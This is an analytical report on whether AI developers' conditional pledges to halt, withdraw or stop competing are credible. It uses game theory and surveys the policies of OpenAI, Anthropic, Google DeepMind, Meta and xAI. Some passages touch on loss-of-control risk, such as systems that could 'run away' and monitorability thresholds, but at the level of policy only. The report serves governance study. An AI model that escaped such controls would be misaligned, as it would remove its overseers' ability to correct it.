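# Conditional commitments by AI developers to drastic measures, and their strategic effects

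## What is a conditional commitment to a drastic measure, and what makes it credible?

A conditional commitment is a public statement that the speaker will take a named action if a named condition is met. Some companies that build advanced AI models have made such commitments to drastic actions, such as halting the training of a new model, withdrawing a model that customers already use, deleting its weights (the learned numbers the model needs to run), or dropping their own project to help a rival's. These steps are expensive for a developer and hard to undo. Sometimes the developer commits to stopping regardless of what its rivals do, and sometimes only if they stop too, which makes the commitment reciprocal. The statement can also be a threat against someone else, such as users who misuse a model.

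A developer announces such a commitment in advance to change what other people do or think, which works only if they believe it. States faced the same problem before AI developers did. After 1945 the United States had to convince its adversaries that it would go to war over interests far from home. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on tied hands, recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling drew on the young field of game theory to propose that a state can make its word credible by making it very hard to break. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, developed much of the vocabulary that people now apply to AI developers, although he was writing about states, strikers and kidnappers.

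### The parts of a commitment

Suppose a developer announces that it will stop training a model if its tests show that the model could guide a novice to a biological weapon. The test result is the trigger, and stopping training is the action. Someone has to judge whether the trigger has occurred, and in this example the developer does so itself. The audience is whoever the developer hopes to influence, perhaps a regulator or a competitor. Many commitments also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer set the commitment aside in stated circumstances.

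Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of the if-then commitment in 2023, set out its general form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them there. His worked example is a model that could coach a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The trigger, or tripwire, is reached if the model's help would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should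 neither release nor keep the model. The drastic measure is therefore a fallback, which a developer never has to take if its safeguards are ready in time.

Each part is harder to define than the formula suggests. Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed this tripwire, because that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Developers instead use proxies, mostly tests that are easier than the real task, and they may act on early signs to leave a buffer. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule the capability out completely, so the judge has a good deal of discretion. In the voluntary commitments he reviewed, the judge was largely the company itself, with some provision for informing the board and an intention to commission outside audits.

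Schelling advised against leaving room of that kind in a threat. He argued that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would rather not see it carried out, so if its limits are vague, both will look for an interpretation that lets them avoid it. The threatened party can foresee this, which makes the threat less credible. Schelling therefore recommended tying threats to visible actions, even somewhat arbitrary ones. For example, a penalty for carrying weapons is easier to enforce than a penalty for intending to use them. A comparable trigger for AI might be the amount of computing power used to train a model. Outsiders could in principle check that figure, but it is a cruder measure of danger than a test of what the model can do.

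The escape clause raises a similar difficulty. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments may include one that applies when a developer outside the commitments is close to building more capable models, since otherwise careful companies would stop while careless ones went ahead. On Schelling's reasoning, any loophole that the audience can see weakens the commitment. That seems right but incomplete, because the commitment should be compared with what the developer would have kept without the clause. An absolute promise to stop even as a reckless rival pulls ahead might convince nobody, so a narrower promise could be more believable in the cases it covers. Its credibility would then depend heavily on who decides that the rival is "close".

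### Promise, threat, warning and forecast

Suppose the hypothetical developer sells a model that could help with cyberattacks, and that even after an attack, withdrawing the model would cost the company more than continuing to sell it. The developer could make four different statements in almost the same words.

- A promise, to the public: "If anyone uses this model to attack a hospital, we will withdraw it, whatever that costs us."
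- A threat, to its users: "If any of you uses this model to attack a hospital, we will withdraw it from all of you, whatever that costs us."
- A warning: "If anyone uses this model to attack a hospital, we will withdraw it, because our insurers would drop us the same day."
- A forecast: "If anyone uses this model to attack a hospital, we will probably end up withdrawing it."

In both the threat and the promise, the developer announces something it would rather not do. Schelling treated this reluctance as the defining feature of a threat, and used "warning" for cases in which the speaker would want to act anyway. A warning needs no commitment device, although the speaker may still have trouble proving that its incentives are as it describes them. The insurers, for example, might be less concerned than the developer says. The forecast commits the developer to nothing, so if it leaves the model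 on sale, it has predicted wrongly but has not broken a commitment.

Whether the statement is a promise or a threat depends on who hears it. A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other party welcomes, so a pledge to withdraw a model can be a promise to hospitals and a threat to hackers. Schelling suggested that a better definition is perhaps a commitment that the other party can choose to enforce or release. By that stricter standard, a public pledge that nobody outside the company can enforce is hardly a promise. He also showed that some threats work only when paired with a promise. For example, a developer that threatens to withdraw a model if users misuse it must also promise to keep it available if they behave, because users who expect to lose it either way have no reason to behave.

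Threats and promises also differ in what the developer must do if they succeed. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a developer can threaten something ruinous without suffering the consequences. If a promise to stop if a rival stops works, the developer has to stop too and accept the losses.

### When the moment comes

A developer may sincerely commit to a drastic measure and still not carry it out when the trigger occurs. The commitment is useful because it influences what others do beforehand, but once the trigger occurs, that benefit is gone and only the drawbacks of acting remain. Schelling asked how one can commit in advance to an act that one would prefer not to carry out.

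Game theorists check for this by working backwards. They start from the last decision, work out what the person facing it would want to do, and discard any plan that relies on that person doing something else. They then repeat this for each earlier decision, back to the first. The players' plans are *subgame perfect* if they survive this check at every point, including points that nobody expects to reach. Even a severe threat fails the check if its maker would not want to carry it out.

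Commitments to drastic measures are unusually hard to make credible. A model capable enough to set off the trigger is likely to be among the most valuable the developer has ever had, so the developer has the most to lose by keeping the commitment just when it falls due. Reputation can help, since people may not trust a developer that has broken its word. But Schelling observed that reputation works best when the speaker can divide a large threat into a series of small ones and carry out the first few as a demonstration. A developer can do this when it threatens to cut off abusive accounts, because it can act against them one at a time, but it can hardly divide the deletion of its best model into smaller steps.

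*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it an overwhelming strategic advantage, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the speaker will uphold. Taken literally, this definition would count a successful bluff as credible. A more useful definition also requires that others have good reason for their belief, based on what the speaker will want or be able to do when the trigger occurs.

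### Two developers, worked through

This example shows the effect of making a promise binding. Two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose to race or stop. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, with Alder's first.

| | Birch stops | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 exceeds 3 and 1 exceeds 0. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of two countries deciding whether to pause AI development, has the same ordering, with explicitly illustrative payoffs of 3.2 for racing while the other pauses, 2.5 for a joint pause and 1.0 for a joint race.

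Now let Alder move first, where Birch can see it, and let Birch say beforehand: "If you stop, we will stop."

Suppose the promise binds, so that Birch cannot race once Alder has stopped. If Alder races, Birch races too and Alder gets 1. If Alder stops, Birch must stop too and Alder gets 3. Alder therefore stops, and each developer gets 3.

Suppose the promise does not bind. Once Alder has stopped, Birch gets 3 if it keeps its word and 4 if it races, so it races and Alder gets 0. Alder expects this and does not stop, so both get 1. Birch's freedom to race therefore leaves it with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if its promise were binding. Schelling concluded that in games of this kind, when the players move in turn, the one who chooses second must have the power to promise.

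Suppose racing alone gives 2 instead of 4, and every other number stays the same. Once Alder has stopped, Birch now gets 3 by stopping and 2 by racing, so it keeps its promise without any device to enforce it. Alder can work this out, so it stops. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or stag hunt. Racing can still be rational in this game, because a developer that is sure the other will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping, so each needs assurance that the other will stop.

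Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which number is right. It might be 2 if a lone racer gains little from being ahead or runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds, and 4 if the winner takes nearly everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and it bases their payoffs on similar factors: the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm uncontrolled superintelligence would do, and the uncertainty of the technology.

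### Why words may not be enough

However, Alder cannot observe Birch's figure. Suppose Alder thinks the figure is 2 with probability *p*. Stopping then gives Alder 3 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, while racing gives it 1 for certain, so Alder should stop only if *p* is above one third. If Alder believes Birch's promise, Birch gets 3 instead of 1 when its figure is 2, and 4 instead of 1 when its figure is 4. Birch would therefore make the same promise in either case, so hearing it gives Alder no reason to raise *p*.

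Economists call such statements cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe them as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages, but reject the common view that they are worthless. For example, a job applicant who would hate a job beyond her abilities has no reason to lie about them, so the employer can believe her. Cheap talk becomes less credible when the speaker wants the listener to hold the same belief whatever the truth is.

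Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement of intention. It is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it, and *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "We will stop if you do" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game it passes the first but fails the second when both sides move at once, because even a developer that secretly means to race would like its rival to stop (it gets 2 that way instead of 1). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a similar example that talk should achieve nothing there. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the players coordinate a good deal. They also point out that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate so long as the other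 player does, though companies playing for very large stakes may not.

When the interests of speaker and listener overlap only in part, talk can still inform, but only roughly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an informed speaker will in effect report only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in, and that in the most informative equilibrium the listener does better the closer their preferences are. A developer that wants to seem a little more cautious than it is might be believed when it says that it would halt over a "severe" risk, but nobody should trust it if it names a threshold of 2 percent. Schelling advised that threats need sharp triggers to be credible, but an interested party's unsupported statement is believable, if at all, only when it is imprecise, so a developer that announces a sharp trigger needs to back it with something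 besides words.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Commitments usually gain credibility from costly signals, which are acts or statements that an insincere speaker would find too costly to make. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. A leader who *ties hands* creates a penalty that he suffers only if he fails to follow through, for instance by making a public pledge that voters will punish him for breaking. A leader who *sinks costs* spends resources at the outset, for instance by mobilizing troops, and does not recover them whatever happens next.

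Sinking costs and tying hands work very differently for Alder and Birch. Suppose Alder doubts Birch enough to race unless Birch persuades it otherwise. Birch could sink costs by, say, spending heavily on a safety institute. The sincere Birch (figure 2) would spend up to 2 to win Alder's trust, since it would then get 3 instead of 1. The insincere Birch (figure 4) would spend up to 3, since it would get 4 instead of 1. The insincere Birch would therefore match any sum the sincere one is willing to spend, so Alder can't use the spending to tell them apart. It could do so only if the same act hurt the insincere Birch more, as selling off the chips it needs for racing might. Tying hands works better here. Suppose Birch must forfeit some amount if it races after Alder has stopped. Any forfeit above 1 reduces the insincere Birch's payoff for racing from 4 to less than the 3 it gets for keeping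 its word. Even the insincere Birch would then keep its word, and a developer that keeps its word forfeits nothing.

Fearon also found, in a model of international crises, that leaders do better on average by tying hands, though at a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon found puzzling because real leaders sometimes seem to. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) describes one way bluffing can occur. Mobilizing troops costs money immediately and also improves the chance of winning, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. In Slantchev's model of such acts, leaders sometimes bluff.

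*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost to this pair: *installment costs*, which the speaker will incur in future whether or not it follows through, and *reducible costs*, which it has already incurred but can recover by following through, like a deposit. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did when they were low. These results may not carry over to AI companies. If they do, a low-cost signal will usually add little credibility unless the company can recover some of the cost by keeping its word.

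A speaker can also make a commitment credible by means other than costs. Slantchev (2014), in lecture notes on credible commitments, lists reducing one's own freedom of action and manipulating risk alongside changing future payoffs. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", actions after which the speaker could hardly do what others fear. Which of these devices a company could use depends as much on law and institutions as on theory.

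### Three possible effects

A developer might deter misuse by committing to a drastic measure, such as withdrawing its model from everyone if anyone misuses it. This threat works only if the potential misuser believes the developer would accept the loss, and also cares about losing the model. Someone planning a single attack may not care.

The commitment might reassure safety advocates, who press for stricter limits on AI. To them it is a promise, and it has the difficulty that Aumann raised. A developer gains from their trust whether or not it intends to stop, so they can't infer its intentions from its wish to be trusted. If they believe an empty promise and relax their pressure, they are worse off than if the developer had said nothing.

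Such a commitment might also provoke rivals. A competitor that expects drastic action against it has reason to act first. Schelling noted that the best defense against a threat is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone has made the threat. He also thought that a nation close to acquiring a decisive surprise-attack weapon may do well to renounce it, if it can find a way, to avoid provoking a desperate first strike. An AI developer that announces what it will do to others once it is far enough ahead sends them the opposite signal.

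These effects can conflict, because the same public statement reaches all three audiences. A device that convinces misusers that the developer will act also convinces its rivals, and it leaves the developer less able to back down if the rivals respond by speeding up.

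## What have AI developers said they would do, and on what conditions?

Since 2018, several AI developers have said publicly that they would stop, or favor stopping, if some condition were met. Few of these statements have all the parts of a commitment. Some are company policy, which staff can apply and critics can quote back to the company. Others are remarks executives made in interviews, which the company may never repeat.

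This section covers statements by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitors Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also covers individual statements by Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's consumer AI business; Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic. Some of the statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

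| Date | Speaker | Trigger | Action | Judge | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI, Charter (policy) | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist the rival | Not named | None, but details await later agreements |
| February 2025 | Meta, safety framework (policy) | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development | Meta | None explicit, but "uniquely" can act as one |
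| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, safety framework (policy) | A model has a dangerous capability without an adequate case for its safety | Withhold general release | Google DeepMind | May depend on what other developers do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (policy) | A model reaches "critical" capability | Stop further development | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Halt lasts until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
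| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (policy) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards | OpenAI | Optional from the start |
| August 2025 | xAI, safety framework (policy) | Running a system would unjustifiably raise the risk of catastrophe | Shut it down temporarily | xAI | None explicit, but xAI decides what is justifiable |
| December 2025 | Suleyman (interview) | A system could "run away from us" | Stop developing it | Not named | None |
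| January 2026 | Hassabis (interview) | All other major developers are willing to pause | Advocate a pause | Not named | Needs worldwide minimum standards |
| February 2026 | Amodei (remark) | China also slows down, and others can verify it | Favor a slowdown | Not named | None |
| June 2026 | Anthropic (essay) | Leading developers in several countries stop together, with verification | Pause | Unspecified verifiers | None |
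| November 2026 | OpenAI (company post) | Building superintelligence would surrender human control | Not build it | Not named | Limits can rise as safety improves |

A useful test for each statement is whether an outsider could tell that the trigger had occurred. If not, the company could fail to act and nobody could show that it had broken its commitment.

### A rival's progress

OpenAI made the oldest and perhaps most drastic of these promises in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. OpenAI says there that it is concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even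 chance of success in the next two years".

An outsider could not tell when OpenAI's promise to help a rival applied, even with a probability and a time limit attached. Two well-informed people could put the same project's chances at 30 and 60 percent, and much of the evidence they would need, such as test results for unreleased models, would be inside the rival company. OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, so it could avoid its promise by finding fault on either count. The Charter has no procedure for the rival to claim OpenAI's help, and it includes the probability only as an example of a possible trigger.

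OpenAI can also keep the trigger from occurring by staying ahead, since the promise applies only if a rival comes close to AGI "before we do". It argues in the same Charter that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the technology's effects on society.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later OpenAI post, presented the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. The cap disappeared when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but the clause survived. Not For Private Gain, a group that had objected to OpenAI's original plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI's new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. The group quotes an attorney in the Delaware office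 who called the Charter one of the key concessions. It also points out that the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. The attorneys general could still act if OpenAI broke its agreement with them, but a general duty to adopt principles does not specify when OpenAI must stop.

OpenAI then made its intentions less clear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), its chief executive, set out five principles for the company but did not include the promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than what Altman wrote, because he did not withdraw the Charter, and the clause was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not explain the omission. The closest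 he came to repeating the promise was saying that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean a pause, but he did not say what would trigger one or offer to stop competing.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it remains committed to the clause, and to describe there how it has prepared. The promise therefore still appears to be formally in force, but it is doubtful that OpenAI has a plan for keeping it.

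### Danger in the developer's own system

In a Bloomberg interview in December 2025, Suleyman promised that Microsoft would not "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence*, 2025). He thought everyone should share this view but called it "kind of a novel position in the industry". Other developers had already published policies under which they would halt dangerous work, so the position was less novel than he suggested.

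Suleyman's version is also the hardest to apply. Engineers might disagree about whether every very capable system has some potential to escape control or none does. In the remarks Bloomberg Law quotes, Suleyman doesn't say what test would settle the question or who would decide it. The headline attributes the pledge to Microsoft, but it is a remark by one executive.

Developers' safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to test models for dangerous abilities and what to do about the results, are more specific. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if OpenAI assesses a model as having "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research, it must stop further development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. Not For Private Gain explains that the framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether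 a model has crossed a threshold. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also order the company to halt a release, even one the thresholds would permit.

Outsiders can learn that this trigger has occurred if OpenAI tells them, as it did in 2026 when it designated its model Astra as critical in cyber capabilities. If OpenAI kept quiet, they would struggle to find out, because the company tests its models before anyone else can use them. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, but left out the commitment to stop at critical capability. Not For Private Gain notes that California can penalize OpenAI for failing to follow this narrower document. That penalty does not apply to the promise to halt, which is in the other policy.

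Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind published comparable conditions with looser triggers. In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to stopping development of a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome if Meta could not reduce the risk. Once a rival's model offers attackers the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the outcome, so a reckless rival could remove Meta's obligation to stop. In August 2025, xAI committed to shutting a system down temporarily if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event, but xAI would decide for itself how much of an increase was justifiable.

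Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, was closer to a promise to halt. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols. The February 2025 version made general release conditional on approval by an internal governance body, which would review the case that the model was safe. The company added that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

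In all three cases, the company itself decides whether its trigger has been met. It can also rewrite the trigger, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply by the time a dangerous model exists.

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving room to revise their commitments. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules, Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a company with a fixed list of requirements is very likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on ones that matter very little, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. Schelling's advice to choose sharp triggers is easiest to follow when the speaker knows what it wants to prevent, and AI developers often lack that knowledge far in advance. But the freedom to revise also lets a company change a trigger because stopping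 would be expensive, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a change based on something it had learned.

Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government, rather than the developer, would then judge whether the risk was acceptable, and could block a model's release if it was not. Outsiders could tell when such a trigger had occurred, because someone other than the developer would announce it. However, Amodei is asking for a law, and he does not promise in the essay that Anthropic will slow or stop without one.

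OpenAI proposed a more measurable trigger on November 30, 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) becomes relative to people. They proposed that the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI favors basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

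Outsiders could check a perplexity threshold more easily than a judgment that a system might run away. Given enough access to the model, an independent tester could measure its perplexity on an agreed set of texts and compare it with the developer's figure. But perplexity, like computing power, is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Those criteria would require some of the judgment that a numerical threshold avoids.

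The November post mostly describes standards that OpenAI thinks all developers should share. Its closest thing to a promise about OpenAI's own conduct is the statement that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Republic World reported in *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI thinks every leading developer should be willing to make this commitment. It would be very hard to catch a developer breaking it, because one that built superintelligence would presumably claim that people were still in control.

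Altman had made similar remarks that September, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He argued at the United Nations that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. This condition would place the burden of proof on developers before training begins. Its effect would depend on who decides whether the case is strong enough, which Altman did not specify in the reported remarks.

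### Restraint by others

In 2025, hunger strikers protesting the race to build more powerful AI asked Google DeepMind to state publicly that it would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

Critics of the strike objected that the other companies were extremely unlikely to agree unless the US government made them, so the promise would change little. They thought the strikers should have asked DeepMind to lobby for a government-imposed stop, perhaps on condition that China imposed one too. Supporters replied that DeepMind could easily make the promise because the other companies were so unlikely to agree, and that doing so would bring the campaign valuable publicity.

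Both sides were right about how much a company would give up by making such a promise. If it sees one chance in a thousand that all its rivals will agree, its expected loss from promising to join them is only a thousandth of what it would lose by halting. The promise is therefore a poor signal of how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Even the critics granted, however, that other people could still learn the company's position from it.

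Hassabis gave a similar answer at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He replied, "I think so," and described an international research center, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, where scientists would take the last steps toward AGI together. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon.

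Hassabis promised less than the strikers had asked for. He said he would advocate a pause, but did not say that Google, which owns his company, would stop. His condition was also stricter than Chang's. He said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. A developer that shares this view can continue as long as any serious competitor anywhere refuses to pause.

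Outsiders could observe part of this trigger. It would be fairly clear whether an agreement to pause existed, since companies would probably announce it. It would be much harder to tell whether every company was complying, because a company can train a model in private. People could also disagree about which companies count as major. OpenAI considered a form of this problem in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. OpenAI expected such an agreement to need the backing of a new international organization, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

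In February 2026, Amodei also made verification a condition of slowing down together with China. That month he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he was very skeptical of treaties in general, but thought a narrower one might be possible, in which countries would agree not to take one particular technical path, such as building systems that keep learning after their release. He said this idea at least did not seem "dead on arrival".

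He had described the obstacle in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, arguing that AI has so much economic and military value that it makes sense for both the United States and China to keep developing it unless there is very strong evidence of danger. He also accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. So he would probably support slowing only if China verifiably took part and the danger was clear enough for both governments to want to slow down. *Policy on the AI Exponential* focuses on a different plan, in which a coalition of democracies shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to its adversaries. None of this commits Anthropic to a date or a threshold for stopping.

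In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could develop their own successors. It discusses a pause by the leading developers, and a commentary from Fudan University explains the conditions. A single laboratory that stopped would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer, so well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop at the same time and under the same conditions, with effective verification. According to the commentary, this implies that both the United States and China would have to take part.

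Verification would solve much of the outsider's problem, because inspectors could report whether the other developers had stopped. But the inspectors would need access and authority that no developer can give them alone. Until governments or a group of companies create a verification system, Anthropic's condition cannot be met, even if Anthropic is willing to pause. The same problem applies to the pledges that several of these executives made in September 2026.

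### A rival's carelessness

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also includes a condition under which OpenAI could loosen its precautions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, and then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

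OpenAI reasons that withholding dangerous help prevents less harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. This argument is fair when the two models are equally capable in the relevant area. It is weaker when OpenAI's model is better or easier to use, because an attacker who failed with the rival's model might succeed with OpenAI's.

The requirement to remain more protective than the rival also limits how far standards could fall. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, and OpenAI was at eight when a rival released a model at three. OpenAI could drop to four if it judged that this added little risk, but not to two. If every careful developer adopted the same rule, they would not undercut the most careless developer, but they might all end up just above it.

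Outsiders could check this trigger more easily than most triggers that would require a developer to stop. Releases are public, and independent researchers can test what a released model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. The public could therefore often confirm that OpenAI had a reason to relax its safeguards, although OpenAI would still decide which safeguards count as comparable. The public would usually have to take OpenAI's word that no reason to halt had arisen.

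In this clause, OpenAI says only that it may adjust its safeguards, so leaving them unchanged would not break a promise. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain, although it had announced in August that it would.

OpenAI could follow both this clause and the one in its Charter without contradiction. It would help a careful rival that got ahead, and might relax its own safeguards in response to a careless one. But OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that its rivals are careless, because it can then keep competing and may do so with fewer safeguards.

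## Have developers kept their word when the conditions arose?

Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish a detailed promise to stop, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it ever had to stop. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted important work several times. Few of those stoppages were clearly connected to a published commitment, so they are better evidence that the companies will sometimes stop work than that they will keep a promise to do so.

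### The promise of 2023

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) called it a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks, meaning disasters in which an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company also said that the framework would evolve. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards against misuse and theft of a model. Once a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have the next set in place. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

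Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its "commitment to pause the scaling" or delay new models perhaps the most notable aspect of its responsible scaling policy, which it said it was adopting unilaterally. The promise was just as firm nearly two years later, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began by recalling a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

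Anthropic also had an escape clause, but gave it much less prominence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how the clause broadened. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, of October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although the clause was in a footnote.

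The policy had its most serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. It wasn't sure the models had crossed the threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, including classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to pause. Anthropic seems to have kept its promise, but that same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that weapons makers were more likely to get help by defeating a model's safeguards than by stealing the model. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

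Anthropic has also admitted to small lapses. In October 2024, it reported in its public log of the policy that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the danger minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment but turned most of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

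Anthropic's only current promises to delay its work are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The appendix covers the first two situations below, and the third includes whatever those two leave out.

| Situation when Anthropic has such a model or soon will | What Anthropic promises |
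|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it at least matches their reduction of risk |
| A close race in which some competitor is careless, or nobody can tell | No promise to delay |

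The third situation will probably be the most common. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said in November 2026 that only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Anthropic will therefore seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. In a close race, a single careless competitor releases it from the promise to match the others. Anthropic also concedes in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

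Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when the evidence about competitors is poor, because Anthropic now needs a reason to wait rather than a reason to go ahead without the strong safeguards.

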